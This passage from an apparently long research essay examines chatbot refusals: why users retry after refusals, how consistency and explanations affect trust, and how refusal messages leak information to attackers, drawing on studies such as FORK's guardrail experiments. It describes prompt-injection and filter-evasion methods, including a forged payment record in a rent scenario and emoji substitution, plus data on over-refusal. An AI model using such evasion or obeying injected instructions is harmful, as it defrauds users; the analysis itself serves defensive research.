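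The survey and the logs measure different things, so the higher survey figure may not mean that people probe far more than the logs show. The survey counts people who have ever tried, while the logs record what happens after each refusal. Someone who gives up after nine refusals and rewords the request after the tenth counts fully in the survey. Grosse and Ebert call all such attempts jailbreaking, but their question also covers people who politely rephrase a harmless request. For example, one respondent was writing a book that needed a gory scene, and another "knew that it had interpreted my input incorrectly".

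Exploring the chatbot's abilities or limits was a motive for 129 people, fun for 121 and getting specific information for 120, and some people gave more than one motive. This matters for the thesis because people with different motives should respond differently to more consistent refusals. Someone who wants information has little reason to keep asking once it is clear that asking never works, but someone who is exploring or playing might find consistent refusals at least as interesting as erratic ones. The survey can't show whether people respond in these ways, because it didn't ask whether their attempts had worked or whether inconsistent refusals had encouraged them.

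Some users notice inconsistency and resent it. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) collects comments from users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. They complain that the rules keep changing, and one writes that "AI allowed this yesterday but not today." Users also treat the restrictions as puzzles and share ways round them, such as replacing words with emojis. The comments don't show that either behaviour led to the other, and users who had no trouble with the filter had little reason to comment on it.

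### How occasional success could build a habit

In psychology, the partial reinforcement extinction effect is the finding that behaviour that was rewarded only some of the time lasts longer after the rewards stop than behaviour that was rewarded every time. If this applies to chatbots, people who have sometimes got an answer by asking again after a refusal would keep doing so even where it never works.

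*Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* credits the effect to Humphreys, who described it in 1939. According to *Affective–associative two-process theory*, researchers have studied it since the 1940s and 1950s with two-phase experiments. In the first phase, they reward one group for every response and another group for only some responses. In the second, they stop or reduce the rewards and measure how long each group keeps responding.

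One explanation is that people and animals take longer to notice that an unreliable reward has stopped. If asking again had always worked, a single failure would be a clear sign of change. If it had worked 36% of the time, as in the WildChat stories, seven failures in a row would happen about 4% of the time even if nothing had changed. At a success rate of 5%, a person would need 61 failures in a row for equally strong evidence of a change.

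*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes two older explanations for why learners keep trying after failure. One is that the learner gets used to responding while frustrated. The other is that the learner finds that failures tend to come before successes, so failure becomes a cue to try again. If the second is right, a chatbot user could come to see a refusal as a step toward an answer.

The evidence from animals is strong. *Avian Emotions* calls the effect ubiquitous, with examples from many species and conditions. The effect also appears in human reflexes. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning* reviews experiments in which people learned to blink at a signal before a puff of air. The blinking took longer to fade if the puff had not always followed the signal. But deciding whether to argue with a chatbot is very different from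 blinking at a signal, so the effect may not carry over.

The evidence is weaker for deliberate human choices. Hochman and Erev (2013), in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, had 24 students choose repeatedly between two buttons. One always gave 8 points. For some students, the other always gave 9. For the rest, it gave 17 or 1 with equal chance, which also averages 9. After 100 rounds, the second button began to give 1 point every time. Students used to the unreliable version still chose it in 6% of the remaining rounds, compared with 3% for the others. Unreliable rewards thus made the choice harder to unlearn, but the effect was tiny. It was much smaller than the opposite effect in the first 100 rounds, when students with the unreliable version chose the second button 68% of the time and those with the reliable version chose it 92% of the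 time.

In a second experiment, with 49 students, the effect of unreliable rewards depended on how many points the other button gave. When it gave 5 points, unreliable rewards reduced total use of the promoted button from 50% to 34%. When it gave only 2, they increased it from 51% to 58%. If chatbot users behave similarly, erratic refusals should encourage retrying mainly among people without a better alternative, while someone who can find the same information with a search engine would leave.

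*Evaluating the Effects of Continuous vs. Partial Reinforcement on Extinction Performance* (Mohamed, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) tested only five adults, who each pressed buttons for points on two visits. On one visit every press of the target button earned points, and on the other a press earned points about once every ten seconds. When the points stopped, most participants pressed the target button longer after the unreliable rewards, but pressing tended to continue in both conditions, and participants also pressed buttons that had never earned anything. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that people may follow rules they have made up themselves, such as trying something different when the last successful response stops working. A chatbot user with that rule would reword a refused request even if retrying had never worked for them before.

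Gambling is the popular example of this kind of learning, because people keep playing slot machines that pay out rarely and unpredictably. However, *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* cites earlier researchers who describe the evidence as sparse even for gambling.

The extinction effect also doesn't quite match the choice a developer faces. The classic experiments compare behaviour that is sometimes rewarded with behaviour that is always rewarded, whereas a developer who makes the refusal boundary consistent replaces retries that sometimes work with retries that never work. The simpler principle that people repeat what is rewarded is enough to predict that new users would then retry less. The extinction effect predicts that people who have already learned to retry will be slow to stop, so a more consistent boundary could be worthwhile and still show little benefit in its first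 few months.

### The missing experiment

The logs show that some people retry after a refusal and that retrying can work, but not that people learned to do this from inconsistent refusals. Kireyev compared people whose requests were refused with people whose requests were answered. Testing the thesis would require comparing people who have used a consistent system with people who have used an inconsistent one.

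Kireyev's method can't easily supply that comparison. It needs a model that sometimes answers and sometimes refuses similar requests, so it is hardest to use on the systems whose consistency might discourage probing. Llama 2 13B Chat refused 68% of the risky requests in its logs, many of them almost predictably, which left too few comparable answers for a precise estimate.

No published experiment seems to have varied the consistency of refusals and then measured probing. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The study gave 599 people a series of 18 replies from a system that refused never, rarely or often. It measured satisfaction and perceived accuracy, but not retrying, and it did not vary how consistently the system refused. The refusals were also unrelated to safety. When the system gave a reason, it was that information was missing or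 conflicting.

A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give two groups of people the same harmless tasks and a chatbot that refuses the same share of first requests. For one group, retrying a refused request would never work. For the other, a third of retries, chosen at random, would succeed. Both groups would then move to a chatbot that never reverses a refusal, and the researchers would count how often each person retried. This second stage should use a different kind of task, because the thesis is that the habit of retrying spreads from requests the system should have answered to requests it is right to refuse. If the second group retried no more often than the first, the case for a steadier boundary would have to rest on other benefits.

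Using existing logs could be an easier way to get a first answer. Whether someone's first resend succeeds depends partly on chance, just as the original refusal does. WildChat includes an anonymised code for each internet address, so researchers can follow many users across conversations. They could find each user's first resend of a refused request and separate the users who got an answer from those who were refused again. They could then compare how often each group resends when a different request is later refused.

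## How refusals and explanations affect trust

Inconsistent refusals may also affect how much people trust a system and whether they trust it about the right things. Researchers have asked many people how they feel about refusals, but almost always about one refusal at a time.

### Trust in machines

Engineers studied trust in machines long before chatbots existed, mostly among people who supervise autopilots, ships and factories. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of that work, explains that trust guides how far people rely on a system too complex to understand fully. A chatbot with several layers of safeguards fits that description well.

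Muir and Moray (1996) tested a model in which trust in a machine has three bases: predictability, dependability and faith, where faith means confidence that the machine will cope with situations the person has not yet seen. They expected trust to grow from predictability first, then dependability, then faith, but *Revisiting Trust in Machines* notes that their results suggested the opposite order. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with students who ran a simulated pasteurising plant that sometimes went wrong. Dependability was the best predictor of overall trust. The research therefore supports predictability as one basis of trust, but not as the main one.

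Users can trust a system too much. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, describes trust as calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See distinguish two failures of calibration: misuse, which is relying on automation when that isn't justified, and disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused their navigation system by failing to intervene when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

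With a chatbot, misuse might mean treating an answer as proof that a plan is safe, assuming the system would otherwise have refused. Disuse might mean giving up on all medical questions after one refusal. An erratic boundary makes both mistakes easier because users can learn little from a few encounters about what the system usually does. If people ask Coin the same question three times, a quarter of them will get the same decision every time and could reasonably conclude that Coin has a rule.

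People learn how a system behaves much sooner when it is consistent. But if its rule for refusing is bad, users who take each refusal as a sign of danger will consistently misjudge the danger.

Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* that people judge industrial machines mainly as tools, while chatbots trigger social habits, such as assuming that a fluent or polite speaker is also competent. If they are right, the wording of a refusal could change how much people trust a system without changing how trustworthy it is.

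### What people choose when one model refuses

The largest study of reactions to refusals, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. On this website, people type a prompt, see replies from two models side by side, and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which labelled the rest. The classifier was right on 88% of the hand-labelled replies kept out of its training.

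The classifier separates ethical refusals from technical ones, such as a model declining to give the current gold price because it has no live data. It also identifies disclaimers, where the model states a reservation but still attempts the task.

| Type of reply | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
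| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%. Pasch suggests that people feel judged by an ethical refusal but accept a technical one as a limit of the machine. Zappavigna's (2025) analysis of the language of refusals, *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, gives this some support. It finds that refusals open with contrition but then tend to raise the stakes of the exchange. Another explanation is that a technical refusal is sometimes the better reply, since a model that answers a question about today's gold price without live data may be making the number up.

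Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompt as sensitive, and 7% of the time when it didn't. About 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal were not flagged, and many of those involved things like jokes or cheating in video games. An increase of one standard deviation in the length of an ethical refusal was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher. The lengths weren't randomly assigned, so longer refusals may differ from short ones in other ways that voters like.

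These votes measure preference, not trust. Someone who wanted help with something harmful will naturally vote for the model that gave it, so a refusal that loses may still have been correct. Chatbot Arena also shows voters the refusal next to the answer they could have had. Because the two responses come from different systems, the votes don't measure how people react when one system contradicts itself.

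### Reasons, redirection and partial help

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 people in the United States, who each rated eight exchanges with a chatbot, 3,840 in all. To control what the person supposedly wanted, the researchers paired a neutral question with an assigned motive in every exchange. One participant might ask how to make fire without matches for a camping trip, while another asked the same thing to destroy evidence of a crime.

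The chatbot either answered in full or held back in one of four ways. It could refuse without comment, refuse with a reason, refuse and offer something related, or give general information and leave out anything specific enough to act on, without saying so. Zheng and colleagues call the fourth way partial compliance.

Participants rated each reply from 1 to 7. The averages below come from adding up the coefficients in the study's regression.

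| Reply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Bare refusal | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

Partial compliance did less than half as much damage as a bare refusal on every measure in the table. Adding a reason to a refusal raised its transparency score by about 1.5 points but its satisfaction score by only 0.8, which suggests that people value an explanation but would still much rather get what they asked for.

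*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denial in two studies, one about technical limits and one about policy restrictions. Participants found a brief denial without a reason the most frustrating and the least useful, which fits the newer results. They generally liked being diverted to something else. Zheng's participants rated redirection about the same as a refusal with a reason, so its appeal may depend on what the chatbot offers instead.

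Averaged over all the replies, the assigned motive made almost no difference to the ratings, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on writing thoughtful refusals rather than on detecting intent. But this average combines two opposite effects. Their regression figures imply that people with a harmless motive rated a bare refusal about 1.1 points less appropriate than people with a malicious motive did, and a full answer about 0.3 points more appropriate. So participants did distinguish between deserved and undeserved refusals, at least when the refusal was blunt. They were also acting out assigned motives, and someone who really wants to burn evidence may judge the replies differently.

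The strongest predictor of satisfaction in the study was how well a reply matched the participant's expectations. But participants rated both on the same form after reading the reply, so those who liked a reply probably gave it high marks for both. The result therefore doesn't show that telling people in advance what a chatbot refuses would make them trust it more.

The transparency scores show more clearly why relying on ratings is risky. Participants rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than a refusal with a reason, although partial compliance was the only version that hid the refusal. They saw only one reply to each question, so they could not tell what was missing. Someone with a harmless question could get a vague answer and believe that no better one exists. A developer who trained a model to maximise such ratings would make users happier but make it harder for them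 to tell what the model refuses to do.

### Refusals in longer relationships

Hidden refusals may also become less popular as people get used to them. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, and interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals. In the survey, both groups rated refusal scenarios on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Both averages were close to the midpoint, at 3.64 for users and 4.07 for professionals. The scenarios came from news stories and Reddit posts, which mostly describe bad experiences, and only 13 of the users had experienced such a refusal.

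In the interviews, one woman, who relied on chatbots partly to manage a disability, distinguished "hard" refusals, which plainly decline, from "soft" ones, which steer the conversation elsewhere. Hard refusals had made her feel ashamed. She thought soft ones might be gentler for newcomers, but over time she had learned to recognise their stock phrases inside otherwise normal replies, and this made her doubt the voice she had come for. She still preferred hard refusals because "they're easy to identify". This is one person's view, but Zheng's participants, who saw each reply once, preferred roughly the opposite. Her long use of chatbots could plausibly explain the difference.

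Several users had expectations that a refusal broke. One had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend and was angry when it would not discuss a subject. Another knew it was a machine with safety rules but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it declined to help during an online quarrel. When a third mentioned that alcohol made him more tired than it used to, the chatbot said it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it. The mistaken refusal of a harmless remark damaged his trust in the system's privacy, although the refusal had nothing to do with privacy.

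Another user switched to Google's Gemini after ChatGPT refused. Records from a single chatbot, like those Kireyev studied, would show only that the user stopped writing.

Users and professionals both wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a conversation became personal. One professional compared this to telling every patient at the start that she must act if she thinks they are likely to kill themselves. A patient who knows this can decide what to disclose, and is less likely to feel ambushed later. This is the most direct support for a predictable boundary in any of the chatbot studies, but it comes from a small group of volunteers discussing an unusually intimate use, and nobody tested whether such a warning would help.

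### Testing a chatbot and trusting it more

People can also check a chatbot themselves, but doing so may reassure them too easily. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to look for problematic or unfair responses from a chatbot. Participants held 551 conversations with it and often failed to find the problems they expected. Afterwards they rated it more trustworthy, whether or not they had found anything wrong.

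Tolsdorf and colleagues think one likely reason is that people treat a chatbot's replies as deliberate and reasoned, though they are partly random. *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, a University of Maryland article about the project, gives the example of a user who confirms that a chatbot won't provide a bomb recipe but overlooks its subtler social biases.

Asking an AI system once how to build a bomb is a poor test even of whether it reliably refuses such requests. A system that answered one time in five would still pass a single check 80% of the time, and a user who took the refusal for a fixed policy would trust it too much. Someone whose harmless request is refused by chance may also take the refusal for a fixed policy, conclude that the whole subject is off limits and never ask again.

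Inconsistency may therefore lower casual users' trust only slightly, because they rarely see it. It would make their trust less accurate, but a satisfaction survey would not detect that. The people most likely to lose trust are those who use a system enough to notice its contradictions, such as Cloudflare's engineers or the Sora users who complained about changing rules.

### Consistency is the untested part

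The chatbot experiments vary the tone of a refusal, whether it gives a reason, and how much help comes with it, but not whether the same request gets the same treatment each time. Zheng and colleagues showed participants each kind of refusal only once, each on a different subject, to stop them from learning a pattern. Pasch left out conversations with more than one turn.

The claim that people trust an AI system more when its refusals are more consistent therefore rests on research about other machines and a handful of interviews. Researchers could test it fairly easily by having people send a request twice, reversing the decision for half of them, and then asking everyone how much they trust the system and how they expect it to respond to ten new requests. The ratings would measure how much people trust the system, and comparing their predictions with its actual responses would measure whether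 that trust is well placed.

The experiments also measure only what people think of a refusal. They don't follow participants long enough to see whether an explanation changes what they ask for next. Studies of social media have examined a similar question.

### Explaining removals on Reddit

Volunteer moderators on Reddit remove posts that break their community's rules, but they explain only some removals. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that explanations were associated with lower odds of a user's later posts being removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which suggests that automated notices may have the same effect.

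The study was observational, so moderators decided who got an explanation. They may have explained more to people who seemed willing to learn, and communities that explain their removals may also have clearer rules. Statistical controls can only partly correct for such differences.

A plausible reason for the effect is that people who don't know which rule they broke can easily break it again by accident. *Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?*, a survey from the same year by Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, reached 907 Reddit users within hours of a removal and found that 37% did not understand why it had happened. People who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say that they would post again.

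The best causal evidence concerns rules that people see before they post. In an experiment also published in 2019, Matias displayed announcements of the community's rules in a random selection of 2,190 discussions in a Reddit science community with 13 million subscribers. The announcements raised newcomers' compliance with the rules by more than 8 percentage points and their participation by 70% on average. Because Matias assigned the announcements at random, differences between communities or moderators can't explain the result. The experiment supports stating a rule in advance, as Tang's interviewees wanted, more directly than it supports giving a reason afterwards.

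### From public posts to private requests

Some of this should carry over to chatbots. Many people whose posts are removed have made an honest mistake, and an explanation shows them what to change. A chatbot user who asked for more detail than a rule allows is in a similar position and could ask for less. But the explanation has to describe how the system really behaves. If a chatbot cites a rule it applies only half the time, users will still meet refusals when they follow the rule and will often get answers when they ignore it. They would soon have good reason to disregard the explanations.

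Some of the Reddit results also depend on users posting in public. A Reddit user has an audience and an account that moderators can ban, and can see how other members behave. Matias concluded that the announcements worked partly by influencing who chose to join the discussion. A person alone with a chatbot has no audience, and can often start a new conversation with no trace of the refusal. The pressure to conform is probably weaker there, so the 8-point gain is a poor guide for chatbot developers.

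The biggest difficulty is measuring success. Other Reddit members can read a user's later posts and report any that break a rule in disguise, but few people besides the user may ever see a conversation with a chatbot. If refusals fall after a developer starts giving reasons for them, users may have learned what the system allows, or how to word a forbidden request so that it gets through. To tell which, someone would have to read the later requests and judge what the users were trying to get.

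## What a refusal message tells an attacker

A reason that helps an honest user fix a request can also help an attacker refine an attack. Users generally prefer refusals that come with reasons, so a developer has to weigh that benefit against the information each message gives an attacker.

### The decision, the rule and the condition

The imaginary system Published, which refuses any request for a quantity, could word its refusals in at least three ways. "I can't help with that" reveals only the decision. "I can't answer questions about quantities" reveals the rule. "I can help if you leave out the quantity" reveals how to change the question to get an answer.

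Information theory measures how much an attacker learns from a response in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose outcomes are equally likely. An attacker who sees only whether the system refused therefore learns at most one bit on average. The attacker learns less when the decision is easy to guess. For example, someone already 99% sure of a refusal learns only about 0.08 bits on average. An attacker can learn far more from a stated rule, because they can also use it to predict decisions on requests they haven't tried yet.

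Published loses little by stating its condition, since its operator is happy for it to answer questions without quantities. A condition is dangerous when people can meet it without making the request safer, for example by falsely claiming to be a locksmith.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured how the number of attempts attackers needed varied with how much each reply revealed. For attackers who adapted to the replies, doubling the information roughly halved the attempts. Attackers who saw only the replies needed about a thousand attempts, those who also saw the probabilities behind each word needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's full reasoning needed a few dozen. Attackers who never adapted needed far more. Kaneko and Baldwin did not vary the wording of refusals, so their figures don't measure how much a stated reason helps an attacker, but they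 do show that extra detail can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed.

An attacker can eventually work out a rule even if refusal messages don't give reasons. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports that outsiders with modest resources can closely approximate a safety filter's policy by probing it.

### The padding oracle

Cryptographers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Some encryption methods work on fixed-size blocks, so the sender fills the last block with padding in a set pattern. The receiver decrypts the message and checks the padding, and some systems used to return a specific error when the padding was wrong.

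*Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) showed that error messages can be enough to break encryption. An attacker who has intercepted a message can send altered copies to the receiver and work out the contents from the errors. Each error reveals only whether the padding was valid, but this lets the attacker test one byte at a time. A byte has 256 possible values, so finding it takes about 128 tries on average, and an eight-byte block takes about 1,024. Guessing the whole block at once would mean searching about 18 billion billion possibilities. Cryptographers call a system that answers such queries an oracle, hence the name "padding oracle".

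The obvious repair was to make the errors identical. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.2* (Dierks and Rescorla, 2008) specifies a protocol that secures web connections. It requires a receiver to send the same alert whether a message has bad padding or fails the authenticity check that detects tampering.

ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) describes how response times gave attackers information even when servers returned identical errors. Servers replied sooner when the padding was wrong because they skipped the authenticity check. Engineers then made servers run both checks every time, but in 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenny Paterson found that a smaller, still usable timing difference remained. Even an early version of the next fix took 18,020 processor cycles to reject a message with a lot of padding and 18,004 to reject one with little.

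Vaudenay had pointed out from the start that even a silent receiver leaks one bit if an attacker can tell that it stopped processing the message. He proposed checking authenticity before padding, so that the receiver rejects altered messages before they reach the check that leaks.

AI systems leak information in similar ways. An attacker can often see whether an agent carried out an action, regardless of the refusal's wording. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) finds that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret it has been given, its ordinary replies carry some information about that secret.

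The comparison is limited because a padding attacker recovers one fixed secret byte by byte, whereas someone attacking a chatbot needs only one harmful request to succeed and may never learn the rule. Hiding the reason for a failure is also a bigger problem for chatbot users. Hardly anyone browsing the web needs to know which cryptographic check failed, so making the errors identical did users almost no harm, but a person whose harmless request is refused often does need to know why.

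### FORK and the rent payment

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an attacker gains from refusal messages when an AI agent handles tasks such as paying bills. A second language model acts as a guardrail and checks each proposed action and reply before it takes effect. When the guardrail rejects one, it writes a message that the agent, the user and the attacker can all read.

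The attacker can rewrite the user's message before it reaches the agent and alter what the agent's tools return, such as the text of a file. The attacker sees the agent's actions and the guardrail's messages but not its private reasoning. In 474 of the 677 scenarios, the user is honest, and the guardrail receives the original request through a channel the attacker can't tamper with. In the other 203, the user is the attacker, and the guardrail can rely only on the operator's description of the agent and its tools.

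Man and colleagues adapted scenarios from three existing test suites and used a new attacker, a language model that adjusts its approach after every message. A program checks whether the harmful action took effect. The attacker gets five attempts at each scenario and is counted as successful if any of them works. Harmless tasks also get five attempts, so a user who asked only once would get fewer of them completed than reported.

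In one scenario, a user asks the agent to read notices from the landlord and adjust the rent payment accordingly. The real notice raises the rent from €1,100 to €1,200. An attacker inserts a line telling tenants to pay into a different account. The agent proposes a single change with the new amount and the new account, and the guardrail rejects it. Man and colleagues compare three possible refusal messages.

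| Message | Effect on the agent | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Silent: the request can't be completed as it stands | Gives up, so the rent stays at the old amount | Learns only that the guardrail rejected the change |
| Explanatory: the new account appears in only one place, and a recurring payment needs two matching records | Looks for a second record | Learns that a second record would satisfy the guardrail, and forges one |
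| Grounded in the request: the user asked to change the amount of the existing rent payment, not its recipient | Changes the amount and leaves the account alone | Learns of no condition that a false claim could meet |

Man and colleagues also ran the scenario in the table. With a fixed message, the agent failed all five attempts to raise the rent. With FORK's messages, it succeeded in four. In the run they print in full, the agent had confused the rent with a Spotify subscription, and the guardrail's message identified which payment was which. That information came from the user's own payment records and revealed nothing about how the guardrail detects attacks.

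FORK produces such messages by giving the guardrail a library of written guidance, without retraining the underlying model. The attacker and the guardrail took turns improving, using 65 pairs of tasks, each with a harmful goal and a harmless one in the same setting. After each round, another model identified which messages had helped the agent recover and which had helped the attacker, then revised the guidance.

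One piece of learned guidance covers confidential lists, such as approved payment destinations. The guardrail may disclose that a proposed destination isn't approved, but it should not name the approved ones, reveal how many there are or confirm guesses. Enough denials would reveal the list, even if each looks harmless, much as the padding errors revealed a message.

### What an explanation costs

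In the scenarios with an honest user, FORK with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail cut the average attack success rate across three agents from 78.4% to 14.1%. The best competing guardrail lowered it to 55.0%. With no attacker present, the agents completed 87.1% of harmless tasks with FORK, compared with 87.6% without a guardrail.

Most of that fall comes from the guardrail blocking harmful actions, which it does however the refusal message is worded. To isolate the effect of the message, Man and colleagues compared several versions of a smaller guardrail, Qwen3-32B, protecting one agent in the same 474 scenarios.

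| Guardrail | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks completed under attack | Harmless tasks completed with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| Untrained, fixed message | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| Untrained, explains by hand-written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| FORK | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |
| FORK, trained against an attacker who could not read its messages | 39.5% | 61.9% | 78.5% |

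The most important comparison is between the second and third rows. Neither guardrail had any training, and the main difference is that one explained its rejections. Explaining raised attack success by 9 points, or about 43 more scenarios, but the agent completed only about 7 more harmless tasks under attack.

The hand-written rules did not make explanations safe with this guardrail model, though a developer might reasonably have expected them to. They required the guardrail to describe a problem that outsiders could check, to withhold how it detects attacks, and never to suggest a fix that someone could satisfy just by claiming something.

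FORK recovered almost all of the lost security. Its attack success rate of 31.1% is within a percentage point of the silent guardrail's, and the agent completed 9.8 percentage points more harmless tasks under attack. Training against an attacker who could not read the messages removed the security gain, leaving attack success at 39.5%. The guardrail apparently must be trained against an attacker who exploits its explanations before it learns to write safer ones. However, Man and colleagues trained each version only once, so the gap between the two trained guardrails could partly reflect chance variation between training runs, which doesn't affect the comparison between the untrained guardrails.

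Explanations may also help attacks even when the attacker learns nothing from them. On AgentDojo, a test where the attacker never reads the messages, explaining still raised attack success from 1.2% to 2.7%. This may be because an agent that keeps working after a rejection has more chances to follow an instruction the attacker planted earlier. The difference is too small to show how much this matters, but attackers' learning may not account for all 9 points.

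### Better decisions and better messages

FORK's training improves both the guardrail's blocking decisions and its messages, so the 8-point drop in attack success when moving from hand-written explanations to FORK can't be attributed to wording alone. Man and colleagues separated the two effects in another test, with Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail. They started with an untrained guardrail and a fixed message, then added the learned decisions, then the learned messages.

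| | Untrained, fixed message | Learned decisions, fixed message | Learned decisions and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 22.8% | 22.6% | 22.1% |
| Attempts that recover after a rejection | 38.5% | 58.1% | 79.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed under attack | 64.0% | 60.1% | 86.1% |
| Tool calls per completed harmless task | 24.7 | 25.8 | 19.0 |

Attack success barely changed. With a strong model as the guardrail, the untrained version with a fixed message was already almost as secure as the full system. The full system was more useful, mostly because of its messages, which raised the share of harmless tasks completed under attack by 26 percentage points. The agent completed more of these tasks than it did with no guardrail, because attacks often divert an unprotected agent from its task.

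With better decisions alone, more attempts recovered after a rejection, but the agent completed slightly fewer harmless tasks overall. The two results can move in opposite directions because the recovery figure counts single attempts that included a rejection, while the completion figure counts scenarios with at least one success in five attempts. Man and colleagues attribute the fall in completed tasks to the fixed message, which gives the agent no information about what to repair.

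This second test does not include a condition where Sonnet 4.5 explains its rejections using only hand-written rules. A stronger model might follow those rules well enough to avoid the smaller guardrail's 9-point penalty. If so, developers with good guardrail models could explain rejections safely without FORK's training.

### When the user is the attacker

The principle behind the rent message is to explain a rejection by citing what the legitimate user asked for, not the rule that caught the attack. This works because the attacker can't alter the guardrail's copy of the request. Even after learning from the message that the user asked to change only the amount, the attacker can't change that request by forging a record.

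A chatbot usually has no such protected request. It has to assess the same person who is making the request, and an honest user and an attacker may send the same words. FORK reduces successful attacks when the user is the attacker. With Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail, the average attack success rate across the three agents fell from 62.5% to 27.5%. But every request in those scenarios is harmful, so they can't show whether the messages would help an honest person. Man and colleagues compared kinds of message only with honest users. Their results therefore leave open whether the principle applies to chatbots.

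A refusal message can probably still include some helpful information safely. A chatbot can suggest a change that makes the request harmless. In Jordan's tests, models almost never refused to explain a topic, even when they had refused to write usable instructions or code on it, so offering an explanation gives an attacker nothing they couldn't get by asking. A chatbot can also state a condition openly if the system verifies it. For example, a developer might give fuller biology answers to researchers whose credentials it has checked. An impostor who knows about this arrangement still has to pass the check. This resembles Vaudenay's repair, in which the receiver verifies that a message is authentic before doing anything with it that could reveal information.

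Pointing out exactly what was wrong is riskier. In the rent example, the guardrail's message could safely identify the recipient as the problem, because the attacker couldn't make the user's request cover a new recipient. But if a chatbot's refusal identifies the detail that triggered it, an attacker learns which detail to disguise. The same information would help an honest user most, so a developer can't always give a useful reason without weakening security. How much it weakens security also depends on how much the attacker already knows and whether the threshold is secret.

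### What current models disclose

Most chatbot refusals don't go into that much detail. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests in 14 categories to 16 models, including GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 16 were the same model with reasoning switched on or off. The models declined in 77% of cases and complied at least partly in 21%. A filter blocked the other 2% before any reply appeared. Another model, GPT-5.5, sorted the 2,461 written refusals by the main reason given. In a check of 77 refusals, its label matched the human one for 72.

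| Main reason given | Share of refusals | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or wrong | 70% | Roughly what the model objects to |
| None | 23% | Only the decision |
| The system's own rules forbid it | 6% | That a rule exists, and sometimes its subject |
| The model is unable to do it | 1% | Nothing reliable about the boundary |

The third column is an interpretation, since Li and colleagues studied the refusals as social acts and did not measure what attackers could learn from them. An attacker probably learns little from an ethical reason, because someone who asks how to hurt a person already knows the request is harmful. The reason would be more revealing on a borderline request, where it shows how the model interpreted an ambiguous phrase, but Li and colleagues chose requests that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe.

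Models differ widely in how much they explain their refusals. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, compared with 9% for GPT-5.3. Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92% of its refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited its own rules most often of any model, in 21% of its refusals.

About 55% of refusals also offered some other help, often in general terms, and 39% provided an alternative, such as advice on securing your own account instead of help breaking into someone else's. Neither necessarily reveals a condition under which the model would answer the original request. A useful alternative shows an attacker something the model allows, but only something it would have provided anyway.

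Filters stopped 9.5% of requests to both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, and the resulting error looks different from a refusal written by the model. An attacker can therefore tell which safeguard acted, just as the separate padding error once showed which check had failed. Anthropic's refusal notices for developers reveal more when they include a category. A developer could hide the difference by giving every refusal the same form, but then a biologist with a harmless question would not know whether to reword it, switch models or report a filter mistake.

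## When hiding or randomizing the threshold helps the defender

Saying little in a refusal message protects a system only if attackers can't easily find the boundary some other way. An operator can therefore also keep the boundary secret, or blur it by refusing some requests at random.

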